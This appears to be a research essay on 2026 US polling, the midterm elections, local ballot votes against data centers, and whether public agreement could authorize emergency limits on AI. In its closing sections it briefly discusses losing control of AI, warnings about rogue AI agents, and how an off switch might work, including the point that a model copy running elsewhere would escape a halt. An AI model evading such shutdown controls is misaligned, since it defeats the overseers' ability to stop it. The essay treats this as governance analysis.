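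Suppose the true share of Americans who think AI is the country's main problem doubled from 1 to 2 percent, an increase of well over two million adults. A standard statistical test comparing two polls of 1,000 people would miss the change more often than not. A pollster who combined six monthly polls of that size and compared them with the next six would usually detect it, because each group would include 6,000 people.

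As a result, the polls pick up growth in worry more easily than growth in salience. Quinnipiac could easily detect a ten-point rise in worry about AI in schools, while Gallup could not reliably detect a doubling in the number of people who put AI first. The evidence supports the conclusion that concern grew and salience stayed low, but not that salience stayed flat.

### Worry about AI under other headings

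Polls that ask people to name the country's main problem may miss some of the worry about AI. Blue Rose found that nearly four in five respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. Someone with that concern may well answer "jobs", which the pollster will record under unemployment.

This could have changed Gallup's results only slightly. From January to July, between 1 and 3 percent of respondents named unemployment or jobs. Even if all of them had been thinking of AI, adding them to the technology category would have left the total below 4 percent in every month. More worry about AI could be hidden in a list with broader headings, such as Echelon's. In June, 10 percent of the voters Echelon surveyed chose "jobs and the economy" as the biggest issue.

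More people worried about AI could be among the 8 to 15 percent of Gallup's respondents who named inflation or the cost of living. In the Echelon Insights survey, 78 percent thought it definitely or probably true that data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, put too much strain on the local power grid. Some of them presumably expect higher electricity bills. But most people who named prices were very likely thinking of gasoline and groceries. Khatib reports that gasoline prices rose 9.1 percent in September 2026 alone and that energy cost 20.4 percent more than a year earlier.

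Other issues can also be absorbed into broad headings. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts chose the issue that Congress should make its top priority. AI got 1 percent in May, and so did housing. Millions of Americans struggle with rent or mortgage payments, so housing probably scored this low because respondents saw it as part of a wider problem with costs.

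Asking people who pick jobs or the cost of living what they have in mind would help show how many of them mean AI. Puck asked a similar follow-up question in July, when it asked everyone who had picked political corruption which kind they meant. Until someone does the same for jobs and the cost of living, the Gallup limit on jobs is the best available guide, and it suggests that too few people mean AI when they pick another issue to make AI a leading one.

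Finding these people would also not establish what they would accept. When Blue Rose asked respondents to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies to keep innovating, nearly 60 percent chose help for workers, which is ordinary social policy rather than an emergency measure.

Data centers drew stronger feelings than AI in general. In Echelon's survey, 62 percent of voters opposed having an AI data center in their community, and 44 percent of all voters opposed it strongly. Fewer, 57 percent, opposed a nuclear power plant. Opposition was 53 percent when the data center was for online searches and video, so mentioning AI added about nine points. After reading arguments in favor of data centers, 58 percent still opposed the AI version. This was a rare case in which a large share of voters held a strong view on something that a local official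 might soon have to decide. However, respondents were judging a building near their homes, and their answers don't show whether they think a company should be allowed to train a larger model somewhere else.

### How politicians read the public

Members of Congress rely on senior aides to tell them what voters care about. In the spring of 2026, the Washington news outlet Punchbowl News asked such aides in its survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* which issues would matter most to Americans in November. Inflation and the cost of living were among the top three for 93 percent of the aides, and AI or data centers were for 6 percent. Democratic and Republican aides differed little on AI (7 and 5 percent) but much more on healthcare (55 and 20 percent).

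The aides were predicting the priorities of voters as a whole, and only 4 percent of Echelon's voters put AI among their own top two. On that evidence, the aides who left AI out of the top three were right, and the 6 percent doesn't show that Congress is out of touch. The survey also doesn't measure how seriously the aides themselves took AI, or whether they thought it could matter in a few close races.

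In Wertman and Kaunert's account of political audiences, what leaders believe about the public may matter as much as what the public thinks. A legislator whose staff rank AI this low has little reason to fear losing votes by supporting or opposing an emergency measure on it. The same legislator would probably be more careful about anything that raised prices.

Voters who did care about AI also had trouble finding a party to support. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent Republicans, and 39 percent neither. In Pew's July survey, 51 percent agreed with neither party on AI policy. This was the highest share among the 12 policy areas that Daniller and colleagues compare, with the budget deficit next at 33 percent.

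Neither party has a lead on AI, which could encourage one of them to campaign on it. This also helps explain why worry did not turn into votes, since people who see no difference between two candidates on an issue cannot use it to choose between them, however much they care. Only 31 percent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, so many people who wanted AI under human control had little faith in the person who would exercise much of that control.

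### Priorities outside the United States

A measure taken on humanity's behalf would need the consent of other countries, and American voters are divided over whether to work with them. In the Fox News poll, 51 percent said the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries, and 49 percent said it should act independently. About six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while about six in ten Republicans favored independence.

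In Seismic's 2025 survey of five Western countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. Technology was also not among the leading themes in Gallup's much wider study, *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), published in February. Adults in 107 countries and territories named the most pressing problem facing their country, and Gallup sorted their answers into 12 broad categories. The economy led in 71 places, with a median of 23 percent, followed by work at 10 percent, politics and government at 8 percent, and safety and security at 7 percent.

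These medians count a small country as heavily as a large one, so they reveal little about the few states whose companies build the most advanced models. Broad categories can also hide concern about AI, as in American polls. Gallup found that people who named work often had in mind the quality, stability and dignity of jobs rather than unemployment alone, and some may have been worried about automation. People in poorer countries were more likely to name economic problems, while those in wealthier and more stable countries were often most concerned about politics and government. Even so, affording basic necessities was among the leading concerns in Ireland, Australia and Canada.

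In countries suffering war or severe violence, people answering an open question named physical safety far more often than any other concern, including the economy. Americans named terrorism in much the same way in the autumn of 2001. No American poll of 2026 has found a comparable response to AI, even when most respondents said it was moving too fast.

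## The November 2026 elections and what followed

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they will take control in January 2027. As of 6 November they had at least 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House (Aronoff 2026, *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*). The campaign was mostly about prices, corruption, the war with Iran and President Trump. But candidates also argued about AI more than in any earlier election, and people in dozens of towns voted directly on data centers. Americans could therefore act on their worry about AI by voting, as well as report it in polls.

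### One percent of votes and 40 of 41 ballot contests

The results look contradictory. A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet on election day, opponents of data centers won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests about them. And when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

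In other surveys, too, most voters named issues other than AI as the most important. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that in a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. Roughly three in ten chose any other issue. In an NBC News poll in October, 3 percent named AI data centers as the most important issue.

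Exit polls made data centers look far more important. They were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two networks have shared exit polls for years, so both figures probably come from the same survey.

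The question format explains much of the gap, as it did in the polls before the election. A voter can call five issues a major factor but name only one as the most important.

In the ballot contests, unlike in all these polls, voters decided one issue on its own. In the invented electorate of 100 voters, Adams would have won such a vote easily. Without contradicting themselves, someone in Ohio could think prices were the country's main problem, vote for the Republican candidate for Senate, tell an exit pollster that data centers were a major factor, and vote to keep them out of town. Many people evidently did something like this. CBS News found that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and still voted predominantly for Republicans.

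The places that held these votes were also far from typical. A data center usually reaches the ballot only where somebody has proposed one, or might, and residents have organized against it. In a small place, this takes little organizing. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a vote on up to $50 billion in bonds for data center equipment. AI can therefore be near 1 percent in a national survey while dominating local politics in a few dozen towns.

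### What the ballot measures did

The contests took place in ten states, and about half were in Ohio. The table groups them using the list in Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, published by the election-tracking site Ballotpedia.

| What voters did on 3 November | Contests | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban on data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
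| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved conditions: zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
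| Rejected rezoning or another step toward construction | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Rejected a review requirement for developments including data centers | 1 | North Dakota |

The last row, from the town of Harwood, is the industry's only win. The measures were less uniform than they seem from the 40-to-1 tally. Twenty banned or paused at least some construction, and nine had no legal force.

The conditions varied. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires it for a data center on one site if the project costs more than $450 million. In Perry, Ohio, developers of very large data centers who want certain tax breaks must give the community financial guarantees. All three rules still allow a company to build if it can satisfy the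 town.

Opponents had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year, bringing their total to 46 of 47 by mid-November (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Four more votes were due in December. Clarksville scheduled its two bond measures, neither of which was a direct vote on whether to build, for 1 December. Hollis, Maine, was to vote on a 180-day moratorium on 8 December. A week later, Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote on a ban on data centers that would draw 25 megawatts or more.

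### Bills, water, land and distrust

Electricity bills were probably the most widespread grievance. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) calls higher power prices voters' main concern about data centers. That would help explain why so few people named data centers as their top issue, since anger about bills shows up in polls as anger about the cost of living. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a post-election survey by Hart Research, which found that voters in closely fought districts blamed AI data centers more than anything else for worsening energy prices, ahead of oil and gas companies and Trump. The article relies on a memo by Climate Power, a clean energy campaign group with an interest in the result, but the finding fits what other sources report.

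Water, heat and pollution also came up repeatedly. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses utility costs and pollution, and says Black environmental organizers had fought such projects for years. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, also cites hostility toward the technology billionaires who own the data centers. Land was the immediate issue in Wilmington, Ohio, where voters rejected four proposals to convert residential land to industrial use.

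Distrust of the companies is harder to separate from worry about AI. People in Buchanan's focus groups described data centers as "soulless" places where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Hearing that data centers also run Netflix and satellite navigation persuaded few of them, because those services already worked well enough. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford who spoke at the same event, connected the hostility to long-standing distrust of social media companies and thought AI executives' warnings about job losses and other risks had made it worse. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angrier about a world they felt was slipping out of their control than about any specific use of AI.

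So AI itself played some part in the votes, but there is little sign that fear of extinction did. In a June survey by Echelon Insights, people opposed a local data center for online searches and video nearly as much as one for AI, so most of the opposition was to the building, whatever ran inside it. The measures also fit this explanation, because their limits are in acres, megawatts, gallons and dollars, whereas Biden's 2023 order used the number of computing operations used to train a model. Grove City would treat a center that streams films the same as one that trains the world's most powerful model if both used the same amount of land, power and water.

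### Is a local halt securitization?

A ban on data centers fails both tests for extraordinary measures, even though it forbids a lawful business, as a ban on training large models would. Local referendums and zoning decisions are ordinary procedure, and towns regularly refuse landfills, factories and apartment blocks without anyone claiming that survival is at stake. Most of the grievances were about costs and nuisances. On Salter's graded test, voters accepted a remedy without first accepting an existential threat, which reverses the usual pattern. In Britain before the Iraq war, far more people accepted the threat than the remedy.

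One can argue for the opposite answer, because the 1998 book allows referent objects other than the state, including economies and communities. A campaigner who persuaded a town that a data center would drain its wells and make it unlivable would have made a small-scale securitizing move, and some campaigners may have argued this. Even then, the threat would have been the data center's water use, and the town's acceptance of that claim would not extend to anything AI might do to humanity.

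The votes matter more for what they show about the public as an audience. In the 32 contests with legal force, voters gave what Roe calls formal support, which usually comes from a legislature. Supporters of the nuclear freeze also won many ballots in 1982, but states had no say over nuclear weapons, whereas towns do have a say over land. People who voted against data centers in 2026 only had to turn up for an election that most of them would have voted in anyway. They did not need to march, persuade a president, or care more about the issue than about prices, and their votes had the same legal effect however strongly they felt.

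Local decisions could also have a large combined effect. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the election to expect short-term moratoria that might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity. If that happened, AI companies would lose much of the computing power they were counting on, without anyone having to accept that AI threatens human survival.

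But people who want AI slowed for safety can't claim these voters' consent. Someone who objected to higher bills has no reason to object once the company pays for its own power, and someone who objected to the noise may be content if the company builds in the next county. Climate Power counts at least 14 sitting Democratic governors who have taken or proposed action to make data centers use clean energy and cover their own costs. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes a related point by the journalist Casey Newton, that companies can move to other states, to other countries or even into space. A limit on training would have to apply wherever the company took the model.

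### Who paid for the AI campaign

Most of the spending that put AI in front of voters went to ads about data centers. According to Climate Power's memo, which cites the tracking firm AdImpact, spending on ads that mentioned data centers totaled $311 million across 137 races, including $234 million from Democrats and $71 million from Republicans.

Groups formed to influence AI policy spent much less. Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate.) Groups that favored regulation spent $44.4 million of this, and groups that opposed it spent $27.9 million. Some of the support for regulation came from within the industry. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of the largest pro-regulation network. Leading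 the Future, the main network opposing regulation, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman.

These two networks' television and digital ads "largely avoided" AI, the issue the networks were trying to influence (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). The networks were trying to elect friendly politicians and apparently thought other subjects would do that better. Their ads therefore reveal little about whether voters respond to arguments about AI.

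Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists, including its largest bet, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat Graham, had run ads about "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

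Yet Public First's results depended heavily on party. Four of its Democrats won House seats, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, while four of its Republicans lost. The only Republican it backed who won, in Gage's account, was Pete Ricketts in Nebraska. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. If voters had been choosing based on AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than other Republicans, and Gage's list doesn't show that they did.

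Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates over AI directly. Gage credits them with "11 for 11" because every candidate they opposed in the general election lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 defeats involve ten people. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that swing. A swing against Republicans can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

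Tomorrow Together spent $4 million attacking four House Republicans for voting in May 2025 for the budget bill that contained the ten-year ban on state AI laws (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). In polls the group commissioned in the four districts, voters were more concerned about blocking state AI rules than about data centers, and majorities said candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote. All four incumbents lost. The ads started less than a week before election day and attacked a vote on an entire budget, so nobody can say how many people switched their votes because of them. But legislators may well conclude from the results that a vote on AI can later hurt them with voters, and in Wertman and Kaunert's account, a leader's belief about the public can matter even if it is mistaken.

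### Did AI decide any votes?

Within a day, commentators disagreed about how much AI had affected the results. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, in TIME, that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim, writing for Transformer, thought AI had played a role but did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

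Chow and Hashim disagree less than their headlines suggest. Chow's claim is about data centers, which Hashim agrees mattered locally. An issue can also shape a campaign without changing many votes. But they differ on how much of the national result to attribute to AI.

Candidates who opposed data centers won important offices. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had promised an immediate moratorium on new data centers. In Ohio's Senate race, where Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of data centers", voters who opposed having one in their community backed Brown, according to CBS News (2026). But the issue may not explain these results, because Democrats also won where data centers were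 a minor issue, and people who dislike data centers may have preferred Brown for other reasons.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried to measure the effect with a scorecard of every member of Congress. It rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats it had counted by the next day as having records favorable to the industry. Judging whether those records hurt them requires knowing the share of such members among the Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also 13 in 15, supporting the industry made no difference. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, according to Mamo, but Abbott lost while Shapiro won.

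Hart Research's survey found that voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI data centers by 21 points, after neither party had an edge in August. Some of this shift may be real, given how much Democrats had spent on the subject. But people who have just voted for a party tend to prefer it on most issues. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues*, reports that immigration was the exception. The Democrats' lead on data centers is therefore weak evidence that the issue won over any voters.

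Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, which counts against the idea of a data center election. Reason, which says data centers mattered, suggests that Republicans had also turned against them, so the issue no longer set the candidates apart. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult districts were more likely to try the message, and would have done worse whatever they said.

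The evidence better supports Hashim's reading. The swing was large and nationwide, voters put the economy first, and most Republicans who opposed data centers stayed with their party. The data center issue could still have shifted the vote by a point or two, enough to decide the closest races. Researchers could test for this by comparing the swing in places with a proposed data center to the swing in similar places without a proposal, or by interviewing the same voters before and after the campaign.

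### The president

At the national level, Trump acted first. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as the Washington Examiner reported that month in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A president can set up a task force without a vote in Congress, so the announcement needed no audience's formal consent. Task forces are an ordinary way to organize a government, but the choice of leader stands out because it hands AI to the official who oversees the country's spy agencies. Balzacq argued that governments can treat an issue as a security matter through their administrative arrangements, without asking anyone to agree, and this may be an example.

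The referent object was probably the nation. Three weeks earlier, Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that he also resisted slowing AI development for fear of giving China an advantage, even as some leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. They also report that 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

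The election changed Trump's tone only somewhat. In early November the president told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". American voters had no direct say in this refusal, which came from the government whose agreement matters most for international limits on AI, since American companies build many of the most advanced models.

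### The new Congress

Democrats can use their majorities to investigate, bargain over spending and block nominees without the president's help, as Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Senator Ed Markey joked about the large number of subpoenas Democrats would issue.

Laws are harder to pass. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced AI models that she introduced in the summer with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) describes the new version, which would give independent evaluators access inside the largest AI companies and require developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents. If a developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately, the government could order specific corrections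 or pause the model. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law at least as strong in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome delaying tactics. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might reach 56 seats. They would then need four Republican votes, or six if they held only 54 seats. Trump could still veto the bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. To override a veto, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if Democrats held 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, Hashim's highest estimates, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Trump's signature is probably easier to get, and Hashim thinks it possible because the president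 hates losing and AI companies have begun to soften their opposition.

The power to pause a model is the closest thing to an extraordinary measure in Trahan's plan. Congress would create it through an ordinary statute, signed by the president. Whether the power itself is extraordinary is debatable. Stopping a company from using its main product is drastic, but aviation regulators can ground an aircraft type they consider unsafe, and few people call that an emergency power. A pause after a specific failure looks much like grounding. An order to stop all training above a certain size, whether or not the developer had done anything wrong, would go well beyond that.

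Trahan presents the bill as something voters asked for. She cites the local ballot measures and the exit polls as evidence that Americans "are done letting AI companies set the rules". Voters who wanted lower bills may well agree with her, and polls suggest that most people favor stricter rules. But a vote against rezoning a field in Ohio does little to authorize a federal power to pause AI models.

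At least one incoming senator ran on a more drastic proposal. Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, called for banning superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He beat a Republican backed by about $1 million from a pro-AI group. El-Sayed described AI as the most important issue of the campaign and tied it to jobs and affordability. His victory shows that a candidate can favor such a ban and win a statewide race in a strongly Democratic year, but not that Michigan voted for the ban.

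| Measure or position | Extraordinary? | Who had to agree, or would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Local bans and moratoria on data centers | No | Local voters, who agreed |
| Super Intelligence Force | No, judging by its form | Nobody beyond the president |
| Opposition to "robust regulation" | No, because it keeps drastic limits off the table | Nobody, although other governments need American agreement for joint limits |
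| Federal power to pause a model after a safety failure | Arguably in content, not in procedure | The House, in practice 60 senators, and Trump |
| National ban on superintelligence | Yes, in content | The same, plus other governments if the ban is to work worldwide |

By early December, none of the measures the government had adopted since October was clearly extraordinary, and Congress had not voted on a ban on superintelligence.

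Campaigners were already looking to the next presidential election. On 1 December Transformer's series on 2028, which also carried Trahan's article, included a poll under the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". How much such a result means depends on the options respondents had. Polls in 2023 found far less support for slowing down when people could also choose the current pace. "Back" is also vague, since a president could back a slowdown by giving a speech, signing a treaty or ordering companies to stop. And the next president takes office in January 2029, so voters can want that president to act without asking anything of the current government.

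## Whether quiet agreement can authorize emergency measures: the arguments over AI

By December 2026 American voters had approved dozens of local limits on data centers, but nobody had asked them to approve an extraordinary measure against AI itself. Writers on securitization and on AI disagree about whether the agreement people express in polls could authorize one. Some of their arguments imply that this agreement is already enough, while others imply that it would not last under pressure, or that it should not count even if it did.

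### Permission without pressure

The most permissive argument runs as follows.

1. Officials, not voters, adopt emergency measures.
2. All they need from the public is that it does not resist.
3. People who accept the warning and favor the measures when asked will not resist.
4. Passive agreement is therefore enough.

Lindberg and Scheingold's account of European integration supports the first two steps. For AI, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) comes close to the same position. It models self-interested governments and finds that a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's interest once the harm from losing control is large enough relative to everything else at stake. In a much simplified version, suppose a government values winning the race at 10 units and thinks racing carries a 5 percent chance of losing control. Racing is no longer in its interest once it puts the harm from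 losing control above 200 units (10 ÷ 0.05), whether or not voters have pressed it to stop. The paper treats public worry as one sign among several that the perceived harm is rising, but notes that worry does not necessarily change policy.

Critics can object that public permission achieves nothing if officials don't want to use it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said the administration and Congress were taking AI's risks too lightly. On that evidence, the government already had permission to act and didn't use it. A defender can answer that the argument is only about what the public allows. In early 2020, officials took emergency steps against Covid-19 when few Americans considered it the country's main problem.

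That answer is fair, but it assumes that people who agree would not resist. They may approve of the idea of a ban but object once they learn what they would have to give up.

### Support when a question names a cost

Many survey questions about banning AI don't mention what people would lose under a ban. For example, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people how far they agreed with one statement supporting a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and another supporting a global ban on data centers large enough to train it. Neither statement mentioned a downside.

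The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) allows a closer comparison because it asked the same 1,007 likely voters both kinds of question on 10 and 11 June. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of adults released on 30 September, asked about costs.

| Measure | What the question set against it | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it (AI Policy Institute) | Nothing | 82% | 8% |
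| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's (AI Policy Institute) | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's (AI Policy Institute) | Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% | 66% |
| Independent safety standards (Quinnipiac) | "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% | 9% |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac) | Three other options for the pace of development | 30% | 47% chose slowing down |

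Support within one survey ranged from 82 to 21 percent. Part of the gap comes from the measures themselves, since a ban on anything more powerful than today's models would take effect much sooner than a ban on AI smarter than humans. People also tend to agree with statements when asked whether they agree or disagree. The two questions on the temporary ban give a better comparison. Support fell from 63 to 21 percent when the alternative changed from no rules to mandatory standards, so at least 42 percent of voters must have preferred the ban to doing nothing but did not choose it over standards. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets the 63 percent more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition.

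The institute campaigns for regulation of roughly the kind that won, and its respondents came from online panels that anyone can join. But other pollsters found a similar preference. Quinnipiac's respondents chose slowing down over stopping, and so did those in a September poll that CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?*

The drawback that politicians mention most often is losing the lead to China. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might give up its lead. Swartz reports this result in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* but gives no exact figures. Most voters in an earlier Change Research survey also wanted to keep that lead. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) cites a 2024 poll in which three in four voters were skeptical of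 racing ahead with no domestic rules to compete with China, though a race without any rules is easy to reject.

Opinion was less favorable when pollsters asked about slowing down. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, so many of them saw the threat but did not make it the top priority.

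Mentioning a drawback therefore reduces support for ordinary rules only slightly, while support for a ban depends heavily on whether ordinary rules are also an option. This matters for securitization because anyone seeking extraordinary measures has to persuade the audience that ordinary ones are not enough. Most Americans do not seem persuaded. Their answers don't show that they would resist a ban, though, since people can prefer standards and still tolerate something stricter.

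The drawbacks in these questions also fell on the country or the industry. The pollsters didn't ask people whether they would accept a fall in their retirement savings or the loss of a service they use every day. They also didn't ask about a treaty that let foreign inspectors into American data centers, or an emergency power to seize a data center. The closest item, in the AI Policy Institute's survey, was coordination with allies on standards, which 55 percent supported and 26 percent opposed.

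### How little it takes to stop a measure

According to one argument, passive agreement is too weak to protect emergency measures from the companies that would lose by them. A ban on training the largest models would cost a few companies billions of dollars, while its benefits would be spread over everyone. Those companies therefore have strong reasons to lobby, sue and fund candidates. Politicians who give way to them lose few votes, because few people vote on the issue. If this is right, opponents can block an emergency measure, or undo it later, at little risk to themselves.

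Culpepper's work on quiet politics supports this argument in general, and some backers of California's SB 1047 explained the governor's veto in much the same way. The quick end of Executive Order 14110 is also consistent with it.

Opponents of an emergency measure can also win in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in less than eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to do it. The companies got their mills back without having to change public opinion. A president who halted AI training without clear authority from Congress would run the same risk, however many people told pollsters they approved.

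But the industry sometimes loses, and it is divided. It lost the Senate vote on state AI laws in 2025 and nearly all the local ballot contests of November 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A company might welcome a limit that also bound its rivals.

People who think passive agreement is too weak can reply that these defeats either blocked a proposal or concerned buildings. A new national restriction has to get through the House, the Senate, the president and, if someone sues, the courts, and an opponent can stop it by winning over any one of them. This reply is convincing about adopting a measure but less convincing about keeping it, because inattention also helps a statute survive, as it did the Patriot Act.

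### A reserve for after a disaster

Passive agreement might also turn into active support after a disaster. Most people already believe that AI could do great harm, and a visible disaster can push an issue to the top of their priorities within weeks, as the attacks of September 2001 did with terrorism. People who had heard the warnings about AI would then recognize the danger and accept the measures that came with those warnings. If so, the low priority voters give AI today is a poor guide to what they would authorize after a disaster.

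The economist Milton Friedman made a general version of this argument in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He thought only a crisis produces real change, and what people do in a crisis depends on which ideas are already available. People who work on AI safety often call a disaster of this kind a "warning shot". Seventy-four percent of voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue than it is now.

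Ideas alone would not be enough. Congress could pass the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks partly because the Justice Department had wanted many of its provisions for years. A government that hoped to act as fast on AI would need several things beforehand:

- a draft law that defined which models or training runs it covered, who could order a halt, and when the power expired;
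- a current record of the largest data centers and of who trains models in them, which Biden's reporting rules had begun to provide;
- staff able to judge whether an incident came from a faulty model, a criminal or a foreign government;
- a technical way to carry out a halt;
- an understanding with other governments, so that they did not treat one country's halt as a chance to get ahead.

An off switch for AI is harder to build than polls suggest. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question included no description of one. The report lists three places to build one. Governments could control the specialized chips through licensing and checks built into the hardware. Companies could revoke access to a running model or restrict what it can do. Someone could also cut a data center's power or network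 connection. The second and third would not stop a copy of the model already running elsewhere.

So far, AI incidents have not made the public treat the subject as urgent. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model, which could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to a vetted group working on defense. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem in Gallup's polls stayed at 1 percent or less through July. A round of public warnings about rogue AI agents followed in September. At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but a single reading can't show whether the warnings had raised that figure. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 percent, almost unchanged since March, and hardly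 any voters said in November that AI had driven their vote. Still, none of these events was a disaster with visible victims, so they are a weak test of the argument.

More fundamentally, a disaster does not determine which remedy the public will support. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 percent said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent said autonomous AI agents. After an attack carried out with AI, the public might therefore want the attackers punished and the companies left alone. If the attackers were Chinese, many people might want American AI built faster. Those who believe in the reserve can answer that this is why campaigners should explain the danger in advance. They could also ask Congress to pass a law now that takes effect only after a defined kind of incident. But that law's authority would come from a vote in ordinary times, and the public's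 alarm would mostly make it easier to enforce.

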